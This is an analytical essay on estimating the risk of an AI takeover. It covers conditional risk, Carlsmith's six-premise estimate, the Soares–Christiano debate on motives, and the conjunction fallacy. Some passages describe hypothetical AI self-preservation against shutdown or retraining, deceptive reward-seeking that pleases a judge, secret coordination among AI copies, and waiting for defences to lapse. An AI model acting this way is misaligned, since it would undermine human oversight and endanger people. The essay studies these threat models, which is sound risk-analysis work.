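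A finding that an AI attack would probably fail is more conclusive than a finding that it would probably succeed. A low chance of success rules out a high risk of catastrophe by attack, but if the chance of success is high, the risk could still be almost anything, depending on how likely AI systems are to attempt an attack. Solid evidence that they would almost never attempt one would also limit the risk, however good their chances of success, but that evidence is harder to get.

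Karnofsky's essay makes a less conclusive argument. If he is right, P(E | A) is high, but P(E) could still be almost anywhere between zero and that value. His argument also needs the premise that P(A) isn't tiny.

The formula also suggests a better way to put his point about the burden of proof. Suppose someone accepts that a coordinated attack would succeed with probability 0.8, and would be worried by a one in a thousand chance of existential catastrophe. They can remain unworried only if they think the chance of an attempt is below 0.001 ÷ 0.8, or one in 800. It is reasonable to ask what supports such a confident belief about how future AI systems will behave, and not having heard a convincing motive is weak support.

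A sceptic can reply that most frightening scenarios never happen, so a detailed story about AI systems uniting against humanity deserves a very low probability until someone argues for it. This is fair, since scenarios in which many things must go wrong together are usually improbable, and Karnofsky's premise does require a good deal. But that doesn't show that the probability is below one in 800, and a sceptic who claims it is needs reasons too. The question is then how likely an attempt is, which Karnofsky took up in a later essay on why AIs might attack.

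### What the cap assumes

The cap fails in the last row of the table. In that row, an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of happening and a 1 per cent chance of succeeding if it does, which contributes 0.1 per cent to the total. There is a 90 per cent chance that no attempt happens, and catastrophe then has a 5 per cent chance, which contributes another 4.5 per cent. The total is 4.6 per cent, well above the supposed cap of 1 per cent.

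P(E) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it lies between them. It exceeds P(E | A) whenever catastrophe is more likely without an attempt than with one and an attempt is not certain. For example, if AI systems attacked early and clumsily, people might notice the danger and respond, whereas without any attack they might gradually lose control. Anyone who considers that plausible can't use the low feasibility of an attack to set an upper limit on the total risk, but can still conclude that an attack adds less than 1 per cent to it.

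The Observatory's objections to the RAND study also apply to the cap. A takeover could be likely even if extinction is unlikely, and P(E | A) has to cover every means an attacker might use.

To cap the risk for a whole century, P(E | A) must be the chance that at least one attempt in the century succeeds. An estimate for a single attempt is too low, particularly for software that runs in millions of copies. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after a hundred. In practice, attempts would not be independent, because people would probably strengthen their defences after the first one, and later attackers might also learn from it.

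An estimate that an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success may itself be wrong. Suppose an analyst reaches this estimate but sees a one in ten chance that the analysis is badly wrong, in which case the true chance of success would be 50 per cent. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9 per cent, and 5 of those 5.9 percentage points come from the possibility of a mistake. A low cap therefore requires high confidence in the analysis, and it is hard to be confident about how a future AI would fight. Feasibility may also change as AI systems improve, and it may depend on the attacker's motive.

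### Conditional risk in physical protection

Engineers who protect dams, water supplies and nuclear sites have been assuming attacks for decades, and they have a name for the result. At Sandia National Laboratories, an American laboratory that works on nuclear weapons and their security, DePoy, Phelan and colleagues (2006), in *Critical Infrastructure Systems of Systems Assessment Methodology*, calculate "conditional risk" as follows:

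Conditional risk = P(success | attack) × consequence

They call it conditional because it assumes that the adversary attacks, which amounts to setting the probability of attack to 1. They add that the overall risk would also depend on how likely the attack is. The consequence is the harm done if the attack succeeds, which they express in dollars as what people would pay to prevent it. Conditional risk is therefore an expected loss, so it can't be compared directly with a probability such as a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

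An intelligent attacker chooses its route, so DePoy and colleagues use the route with the highest conditional risk, rather than adding up the risks from every route as an analyst would for random accidents. For example, suppose an intruder would get through each of two doors 10 per cent of the time and a third door 60 per cent of the time, with the same losses in each case. The analysis should then use the risk from the third door. Likewise, P(E | A) for an AI attack should reflect the best plan that the AI could find, not the average of the plans that analysts have thought of.

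Even though they assumed an attack, DePoy and colleagues thought they knew too little about computer security to give precise probabilities. They therefore let an analyst assign shares of the evidence to ranges of values. In their example, 20 per cent of the evidence points to a value between 0 and 10, 35 per cent to a value between 2 and 25, and 45 per cent to a value between 82 and 100. The probability that the value exceeds 20 is at least 45 per cent, because the highest range lies entirely above 20, and at most 80 per cent, because a value in the middle range might also exceed 20. Estimates of whether an AI attack would succeed could take a similar form, and giving a wide interval would be more honest than giving a single number.

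Engineers leave out the probability of attack mainly because they can't estimate it well. Gregory Wyss, who worked on the 2006 report, explains in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)* (2022) that an analyst would have to judge whether a suitable group will exist during the period, whether it will want what the attack could achieve, and whether it will find a weakness and obtain the tools to exploit it. The analyst would also have to judge whether the group will accept the sacrifices and the chance of failure, and whether it will prefer this target to every other. A change in any of these could alter the estimate overnight, while a security system has to last for years.

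Others working on security have reached similar conclusions. In the National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), a committee advising on the American nuclear weapons complex found no comprehensive analytical basis for assigning probabilities to a creative adversary's strategies. The journal article *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* warns that a best guess at a threat's likelihood can lead to an exaggerated response or a false sense of security. It recommends measuring how well a facility would resist an attack.

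The engineers still consider motive. The National Research Council committee also thought it essential to understand an adversary's objectives and how the adversary sees the security system. Wyss's method includes two questions an attacker would ask, "Could I do it if I wanted to?" and "Would I do it if I could?" He thinks estimates of an attack's likelihood are useful in the short term, when intelligence agencies know something about particular attackers. He replaces them with a measure of how difficult the attack would be only for long-term planning.

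Conditional risk works best for comparing places to protect. Suppose an attack on one site has a 20 per cent chance of success and would cause 100 million dollars of damage if it succeeded, while an attack on a second site has a 50 per cent chance and would cause 60 million. Their conditional risks are 20 million and 30 million dollars. If the two sites are equally likely to be attacked, the second carries the greater overall risk, however likely an attack is. But if attackers are twice as likely to choose the first site, it carries the greater risk. The unknown probability of attack can be ignored only when it is the same for everything being compared.

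The probability of an attack matters when someone wants to know how much to worry about AI, because that question is about the overall risk. Engineers who assume an attack on a waterworks can take the attackers' existence for granted, since thieves, saboteurs and terrorists exist even if nobody knows whether any of them will attack it. No AI system capable of defeating humanity exists, so assuming an attack by one also assumes that someone has built it. Researchers who study AI attacks would do well to adopt the engineers' label, "conditional risk", because readers are less likely to mistake it for a forecast.

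### A full chain from building AI to catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the whole risk, including the parts that a conditional analysis leaves out. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

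The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The table gives his original estimates and the part of the risk each mainly concerns.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 | What it mainly concerns |
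|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Whether a capable attacker can exist |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Human choices |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Propensity |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | Propensity, with some feasibility |
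| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Feasibility |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement of value |

Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5 per cent.

The division between propensity and feasibility is not perfectly clean. Carlsmith's fourth premise already includes some success, because a system has to be fairly good at seeking power to do a trillion dollars of damage. Whether the damage grows into disempowerment depends on how many systems join in and how well people respond. But *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) draws the line in roughly the same place, with one claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power and a separate claim that this will permanently disempower humanity.

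Carlsmith's estimates fit the formula if destructive power-seeking on the trillion-dollar scale counts as the attempt. His first four premises then give P(A), about 13.5 per cent, and the last two give P(E | A), 38 per cent. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith but studied only feasibility would report 38 per cent, more than seven times his estimate of the overall risk.

In Carlsmith's calculation, a low estimate of feasibility is more decisive than a high one. If disempowerment were certain to follow from such power-seeking, and his other estimates stayed the same, the total would rise from 5 to about 13 per cent. If it followed only 1 per cent of the time, the total would fall to about 0.13 per cent. A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith only about whether AI could win might therefore end up far below his estimate, but no higher than about 13 per cent.

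Carlsmith gives reasons for each estimate, including the reasons about propensity that Karnofsky's essay lacks. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways. But a developer may only need a system that doesn't do so in the situations it actually meets, and he is much less sure how hard that would be. Training heavily against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve it. A system might pretend to be safer than it is, but he considers this fairly specific behaviour and expects developers to look for it. He therefore arrives at an estimate of 40 per cent. For the next premise he also has to predict human behaviour, since he expects warning signs but doubts that every developer will heed them.

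In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. His 65 per cent for the first premise came from forecasts of AI progress that are now more than five years old, and he invited readers to substitute their own. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the others unchanged would raise his original total from 5 to almost 10 per cent.

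He didn't claim much precision for it in 2021 either. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah, a researcher who wrote about the report in the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later thought should be about 4. The agreement counts for less because both were assigning probabilities to the same six premises, and Shah called the differences tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

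Some critics objected to the premises themselves. People are reluctant to give any statement a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. Carlsmith recognised this and tried a version with only three premises, which again gave about 5 per cent, although he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a more basic objection, which is that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when one could ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Breaking the second question into steps would tend to make safety look improbable instead.

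A commenter on the forum post for *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe means being 95 per cent confident that there won't be one, and found this "an awful lot of confidence". This is the same challenge as Karnofsky's "Why wouldn't it be?", expressed as a number. Here, though, readers can see which estimates the confidence rests on and argue about them one at a time.

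Carlsmith thought his total was somewhat too low even for the kind of catastrophe he was studying, because AI systems might seek power and succeed without every premise being true. For instance, a developer might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and those in which misaligned systems cause disaster without seeking power. His 5 per cent therefore omits most of the other half of the formula, P(not A) × P(E | not A).

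## What changes when a motive is specified

An AI's motive for attacking humanity affects what it has to achieve, when it acts, which methods it chooses and who joins it. The chance that an attack disempowers humanity therefore depends on the motive as well as on the AI's abilities and human defences. Carlsmith estimated separately how likely AI systems are to seek power destructively and how likely that is to end in humanity's disempowerment. Splitting the risk this way is legitimate, but it encourages people to treat the second probability as independent of the AI's motive.

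Suppose an AI could have only two motives for an attempt, M₁ and M₂. The chance of a catastrophe given an attempt is then an average over the two:

P(E | A) = P(M₁ | A) × P(E | A and M₁) + P(M₂ | A) × P(E | A and M₂)

Here P(M₁ | A) is the chance that an attempt, if one happens, comes from the first motive. In an invented example, the first motive leads an AI to aim at extinction, and 2 per cent of its attempts succeed. The second leads it to aim at control, and 30 per cent succeed. If nine attempts in ten come from the second motive, P(E | A) is 27.2 per cent. If nine in ten come from the first, it is 4.8 per cent. An analyst who gives a single figure without mentioning motives has still given each motive some weight, probably without noticing.

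### What the attacker has to achieve

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND depended on the difference between an AI that aims at extinction and one that aims at control. An AI might also be indifferent to people. It wouldn't search for survivors or try to spare anyone, so people would survive only if its projects happened to leave them somewhere to live.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a superintelligent AI of this kind would kill everyone. Living things contain energy, which the AI could use to slightly speed up whatever it was doing. People often reply that there is vastly more energy elsewhere in the solar system. Soares answers that the AI doesn't have to choose. It would take the energy in Earth's living things as long as collecting it was worth the effort, and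 it would also take the Sun's energy, which would freeze the Earth.

Soares's other main reason, besides resources, is that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch all of them indefinitely. He also doubts that people would survive as trading partners. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car was invented, and the remaining horses survive because some people like them. Humans keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful, but a sufficiently capable AI could do that with the matter in human bodies.

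Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that Soares should have asked how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth habitable would slow its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. He argued that with so little to gain, even a slight preference about whether people live would determine whether the AI killed them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on the environment, or on showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

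Soares answered that he had only meant to show what a completely indifferent AI would do. Whether an AI would be completely indifferent was a separate question, and he was pessimistic about that too. He thought making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He accepted that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to replace existing humans with a version it liked better, just as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to stop wild animals suffering.

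The two positions can both be true. Soares is probably right about an AI with no preference at all for human survival, and Christiano is right that this condition is hard to meet. Both are describing an AI that has already won, and its abilities are the same whether or not it has such a preference. The survival of eight billion people could then depend on whether the AI would devote a billionth of its resources to keeping them alive, which research on weapons and defences can't reveal.

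Christiano thought an AI takeover would kill billions of people about half the time, but mostly for reasons other than pure indifference. Rival AIs at war might strip the Earth in a hurry to win. A relatively weak AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of beating them. An AI might also want something specific that left no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He considered each of these more likely than death through pure indifference.

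In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and humanity would have about a 25 per cent chance of extinction within 300 years. He attributes about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion that destroys the human habitat, about 5 to killing during the takeover itself, and about 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people. In the 75 per cent of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which brings the expected deaths to roughly half.

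The estimate for industrial expansion depends mainly on motive. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, either because they cared slightly or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. He puts the chance that a small reason would not be enough at about 20 per cent, which gives roughly a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that such a reason exists and suffices. It might not suffice if the AIs were too impatient to accept a month's delay, or if they were racing each other and none could slow down without falling behind. They might also never get round to it, since human organisations are bad at carrying out very minor priorities, even those that need very few resources.

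One commenter on the Redwood Research post accepted the reasoning but put the chance that the AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using that figure instead of Greenblatt's 85 lowers the 70 per cent to about 10. The commenter mainly argued that an AI that cared about people in a way they would recognise would be the product of largely successful alignment, and so wouldn't have taken over. This is a good point about conditional estimates in general, because assuming a takeover means assuming that something went wrong with the AI's goals, which are then probably worse for people than those of an average AI.

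Greenblatt also lowered his own estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, from 50 per cent in a comment on Soares's post to about 20 per cent. He describes the new estimates as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and he doesn't think that changing the chance of extinction from 10 to 90 per cent should much affect what people do. That is reasonable for someone trying to prevent a takeover, because a takeover that spared everyone would still be an existential catastrophe. But whether AI will cause extinction depends mostly on a disputed question about motive, which RAND's analysis of weapons doesn't address.

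### When the attacker acts

Analysts who assume an attack also have to assume when it happens. If they choose the time arbitrarily, they can seriously underestimate an attacker that chooses its moment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a terrorist who attacks only on a day when the chance of success is at least p. A more patient terrorist sets p higher, waits longer and succeeds more often. Analysts therefore can't give a definite value for the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" until they specify how patient the attacker is.

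Suppose an AI's attack would have a 5 per cent chance of success in nine years of a decade and a 60 per cent chance in the other year, when an important defence has lapsed. The defenders don't know which year that will be, but the AI will recognise it. An analyst who assumes that the attack comes in a random year calculates a 10.5 per cent chance of success (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60). If better defences reduce only the chance of success in the worst year, from 60 to 40 per cent, the analyst's figure falls to 8.5 per cent. The table gives the actual risk over the decade from an AI that is determined to attack but will make only one attempt.

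| When the AI attacks | Risk with the old defences | Risk with the better defences |
|---|---|---|
| At the first opportunity | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| When its chance of success is at least 30% | 60% | 40% |
| When its chance of success is at least 50% | 60% | 0%, because it never attacks |

The analyst's figure is correct only for the AI that attacks at the first opportunity. With the old defences, the risk from the two patient AIs is almost six times as high, so 10.5 per cent is not an upper limit. The analyst also undervalues the better defences. They lower the analyst's figure by just two percentage points, but they remove the whole risk from the most cautious AI because it never gets an opportunity it would take. That AI still has a motive to attack, however, and would do so if the defences lapsed badly enough in a later decade.

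How long an AI would wait depends on what it wants. An AI that hopes to control the distant future loses little by waiting ten years, but one that expects its developer to retrain or replace it next month may have to act now or give up, even if its chances are poor. If many AIs consider an attack, those that go ahead will tend to be the ones that have overestimated their chances, so attempts may succeed less often than the attackers expect.

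An AI's patience also affects both how likely it is to attempt a takeover and how deadly a successful one would be. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI has less reason to attempt a takeover, because much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won. It would also be more willing to accept a deal with people. But if it did take over, it would be less willing to delay its expansion to keep them alive. An analyst who estimates the probability of an attempt and the probability that a successful one would kill people, each for a typical AI, and then multiplies them will miss this correlation. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, lists the failure to allow for such correlations among the basic faults of the formulas used in counterterrorism.

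### Which target and method it chooses

The American government has debated how to model an attacker's choices. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), assessments of bioterrorism had traditionally concentrated on vulnerabilities and worst cases, with little attention to actual adversaries. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed a model that included the terrorists. It ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using experts' probabilities for each stage of an attack, some of which were the terrorists' own decisions, such as which target to choose.

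A National Research Council committee reviewed the model in 2008 and advised the department not to use it. One of the committee's main objections was that the model treated terrorists' decisions like natural disasters, as random events with fixed probabilities. Terrorists watch what defenders do and look for weaknesses, so the committee wanted analysts to calculate the probability of each action from the adversary's aims and options instead of using it as an input.

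*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five members of the committee, illustrates the objection with the September 11th attacks. Before the attacks, experts using the department's method would have assigned a small probability to al-Qaeda's choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing planes as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the threat look insignificant, even though al-Qaeda's planners chose the attack because they thought it would work. The example is a little unfair, because any one detailed plan is unlikely in advance, and a complete model would add up the risks from all the others. But defenders do use such models to rank particular threats, and the criticism of that use is sound.

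The Department of Homeland Security (2008) disputed the recommendations in a technical review of the committee's draft. Two years later, Ezell and coauthors defended the department's general approach. They argued that all probabilities, whether of terrorism, earthquakes or machine failures, depend on what the person assigning them knows.

Brown and Cox's paper is a reply, and most of it consists of small invented examples. In one, a terrorist can attempt either attack A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. A terrorist who knows only the odds of success will choose B, so the defender should prepare heavily for B, which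 saves 540,000 lives in expectation.

Now suppose the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would. If so, he uses B, and otherwise he tries A. Preparing heavily for B still saves 540,000 lives in expectation, but preparing lightly for both now saves 576,000. The best defence has changed because the attacker can learn something that the defender can't, even though the odds of each attack are the same as before.

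The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Brown and Cox draw. The 60 and 40 per cent are the defender's probabilities for what the attacker will do, so Ezell's side is right that a defender can have such probabilities. But the defender got them by working out what the attacker wants and could discover. Experts who just guess how often terrorists choose B would miss the effect of the attacker's research. When defenders don't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best in the worst plausible case.

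Brown and Cox also consider a terrorist who can investigate both attacks. He attacks only if at least one of them will work, which happens 72 per cent of the time. They regard this as the safest case for the defender, because in the others an attack is certain. On their own figures, however, a successful attack is more likely than when the terrorist has to gamble on B (72 per cent against 60 per cent), because every attack he makes succeeds. Fewer attempts don't always mean less risk, and the same would be true of an AI that could test its plans in simulation before acting.

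Past success rates can mislead defenders for a related reason. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender has records of about 2,100 attacks but doesn't know that an elite group carried out some of them and ordinary members the rest.

| Who attacked | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
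| All attackers together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is nearly twice as likely as A to succeed for either group, but the defender, who sees only the last row, would conclude that A is the greater weakness. B looks harder only because the less skilled attackers usually tried it. If the defender strengthens defences against A and the elite members switch to B, more attacks will succeed than before. Records of AI misbehaviour could have the same fault. If mostly weak systems have tried a certain method, its low success rate is a poor guide to what a capable system would achieve with it.

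Cox recommends models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the attacker with the least attractive options. Such a model needs to specify the attacker's objective, because the best response is the one that is best for the attacker. At Sandia, DePoy and colleagues avoided this by using the route with the highest conditional risk, but they measured risk by the defender's losses. An AI with its own aims might rank the routes differently. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of gaining control through political influence and a 20 per cent chance through a war that would kill most people. Defenders who are most worried about deaths will prepare for the war, but an AI that wants control will choose politics.

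RAND's three scenarios are suitable tests for an AI that wants human extinction. An AI that wanted to rule or use people would have good reason to avoid all three, and an indifferent AI would turn to something like geoengineering only if it had a use for the factories. To find out what these other attackers could do, an analyst would first have to ask what each was trying to get, and then draw up a different list of methods.

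### Whether AIs act together

Karnofsky's scenario requires AI systems to unite against humanity, and only some motives would lead them to do so. Identical copies of a system would cooperate if they shared a goal about the state of the world. If every copy wants the same factory built, it doesn't matter to any of them which copy builds it. But if each copy wants to keep itself running, or to receive a reward of its own, their goals conflict in practice even though they are worded identically, as when two people each want to be president. Such copies might still agree to divide the gains from an attack, but each would need some reason to trust the others to keep the agreement afterwards.

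A conspiracy also has to stay secret, and small differences in motive can make that very hard. Suppose each AI that hears of the plan has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it to people, independently of the others. The plan has a 37 per cent chance of staying secret among 100 AIs, about one chance in 23,000 among 1,000, and effectively no chance among millions. But if the AIs are copies that reason alike, their decisions are not independent. In the extreme case, either all of them would report the plan or none would, and the chance of secrecy would be 99 per cent however many there were. The size of the conspiracy, which made Karnofsky's scenario frightening, is an advantage only if the AIs' motives are closely aligned with each other.

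Disunity among AIs makes a takeover harder, but Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after one. A society of AIs at peace would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days to spare people, whereas an AI in the middle of a war could lose everything. Greenblatt adds in the Redwood Research notes that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, and that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. So an analyst who assumes that the AIs are united may overestimate the chance of a takeover and underestimate the deaths that would follow it.

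### Why a motive makes a scenario more convincing

Adding a motive to a scenario can also make it seem more likely to readers, even though the added detail cannot make it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 171 students at the University of British Columbia a description of a Mr P., a mild-mannered but secretive man who owned an import-export company and had a conviction for smuggling. The police were investigating him again. The students ranked four possible conclusions of the investigation from most to least probable. Three of these, that he was a child molester, a spy or a drug addict, were the same for every student.

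The fourth conclusion came in two versions. One group of 86 students read that Mr P. had killed one of his employees. The other 85 students read that he had killed one of his employees to stop him talking to the police. Students ranked the conclusions by probability, with 1 as the most probable. The version without a motive had an average rank of 3.17, and the version with a motive had an average rank of 2.90. In the first group, 23 per cent thought the killing was more likely than drug addiction, compared with 50 per cent in the second.

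Taken together, the two groups' answers are inconsistent. Every case in which Mr P. killed an employee to silence him is also a case in which he killed an employee, and he might have done it out of revenge or in self-defence instead. In general:

P(attack and motive) = P(attack) × P(motive | attack)

The last term can't be more than 1, so an attack for a particular reason can't be more probable than an attack for any reason at all. This is the conjunction rule, and psychologists call breaking it the conjunction fallacy.

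Tversky and Kahneman think that people break the rule because they judge how well a cause would explain an effect rather than how likely both are to happen. They found in similar problems that adding a motive tends to increase the judged probability when the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't one the reader would have thought of immediately. Experience with forecasting doesn't seem to prevent the error. At a congress in Istanbul in 1982, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability of events in the following year. Those asked about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave an average of 0.14 per cent, while those asked about a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break gave 0.47 per cent.

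Evidence that an AI has a particular motive can greatly raise the probability of an attack. To use made-up figures again, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a future AI will have a certain goal. It has a 20 per cent chance of attempting an attack if it has the goal, and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. The probability of an attempt because of this goal is then at most 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, and the probability of an attempt for any reason is 2.9 per cent. Someone who reads a vivid story about an AI with this goal may estimate a probability closer to 20 per cent, which would be right only if they had learned that the AI really has the goal.

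A story can also draw attention to a possibility that the reader had overlooked. Someone who had never considered that an indifferent AI might kill people for resources may reasonably raise their estimate after reading Soares. They should then raise the overall probability of an attack by at least as much as the probability of the version they have just read. Tversky and Kahneman's students each saw only one version of the killing, so none of them contradicted themselves, and some of those who read about the motive may likewise have thought of a possibility that the others missed.

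Later researchers questioned how robust the conjunction fallacy is. Most of the dispute concerns another problem from the same paper, about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. In one version, 85 per cent of students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated this version with 361 students in California. Among students who worked alone with no reward for a correct answer, 58 per cent made the error. Offering four dollars for the correct answer reduced this to 33 per cent, and among students who could also discuss the question in groups of three it was about 10 per cent. The economists concluded that the fallacy was not a serious concern for economics.

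Others have suggested that the students didn't misjudge the probabilities. As Charness and colleagues explain, the economist Colin Camerer pointed out that someone offered both statements may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case neither answer is a mistake. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler found that over 80 per cent of students made the error when he asked for probabilities, but only 20 per cent did when he asked how many people in a group would fit each description.

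Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated some of this. They had found similar errors when students bet real money on rolls of a die, where the meaning of "bank teller" couldn't be the cause. Camerer's explanation also doesn't fit the case of Mr P. very well. The students who read that he had killed an employee never saw the version with the motive, so they had little reason to think that the statement excluded it. But Charness and colleagues didn't test that problem, and the difference in average rank was already small. The Linda results suggest that the effect of a motive would also shrink if people had a reason to think carefully or talked it over. People who read an AI scenario alone, without a second version to compare it with, are in much the same position as the original students.

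Karnofsky's premise that AI systems attack "for some weird reason" sounds less plausible than a story with a specific motive, but it must be at least as probable as any such story because it covers every motive. A critic who shows that an AI would not hate people has therefore ruled out only one reason for an attack. But a writer who supplies a convincing motive may persuade readers that an attack is likely without giving any evidence that an AI would have that motive.

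The experiments also point to a partial remedy. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent wrongly gave a higher figure for the second group. The error rate fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 11 per cent when they also worked with numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. Forecasters could imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many contain an AI with the specified motive, how many contain an attempted attack of any kind, and then how many contain both.

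## Where a motive could come from, and catastrophes that need none

Someone who finds Karnofsky's premise of an attack "for some weird reason" realistic can argue that nobody needs to identify the motive, because it could come from many sources. An AI might develop goals in training that give it a reason to attack, or a person might order it to attack. The Existential Risk Observatory relied on this kind of argument when it assumed that at least one of many systems or users would supply the objective. AI might also cause a catastrophe without anyone attacking.

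How much this argument proves depends on how likely each source is to produce an attempt, and on what sort of attacker would result.

### Goals that make power useful

Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch coffee. The robot can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody told it to stay on. Money, computing power and freedom from interference might help it too, as they would with many other tasks. This overlap in what helps with different goals is called instrumental convergence, and Bostrom infers from it that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such things, whatever their final goals. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives a journalist much the same argument about survival.

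If the thesis is true, an analyst can predict something about an AI's behaviour without knowing what it ultimately wants. Karnofsky uses it in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, where he takes up the question he had earlier set aside. He says an AI "aims" for something in the sense that a chess computer aims for checkmate, by calculating which moves are likely to lead there. He then imagines that someone asks an AI assistant with a web browser and some access to a bank account to get them a great television at a great price. Deceiving a seller or exploiting a security flaw could help the assistant do that, without any malice.

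Karnofsky accepts that a company would probably notice an assistant behaving like this and train it to stop, but he worries that training removes only the behaviour people detect. Suppose a judge rewards an AI for answers that seem right to him, and he is wrong about some questions. An AI that answers honestly loses marks on those questions. An AI that says whatever the judge will believe gets those marks too, so it scores higher overall. Adding a panel to check the judge's marking only teaches the AI to please the panel. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly warns that punishing visible power-seeking could end up rewarding discreet power-seeking.

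He also expects training to produce aims that nobody intended. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but humans came to aim for things like status and pleasure, and invented birth control. An AI that developers reward for useful inventions might similarly come to aim for something that usually accompanies the reward, such as a digital record of human approval. If the aim is ambitious enough, controlling the world would help the AI achieve it.

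This conclusion depends on Karnofsky's stated assumptions that developers build very powerful AI by trial and error and take no specific measures against the problems he describes. Under those conditions, he thinks disaster is more likely than not. He also admits exceptions. An AI that aims to win a chess championship fairly can't do so by seizing the world's resources, and one that aims to sit in a chair for five minutes has no use for them.

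Karnofsky doubts that ambitious training would leave AIs with modest aims, and sketches one reason. An AI that wanted only to double its computing power would behave well until it got the chance to do so, then stop being useful, and its developers would replace it. After many rounds of this, the AIs still in service would tend to be those whose aims are hard to satisfy. The argument is ingenious, but it assumes that developers would keep replacing failed systems without learning why they failed. He finds the step from unintended aims to existential danger less convincing than the rest of his essay.

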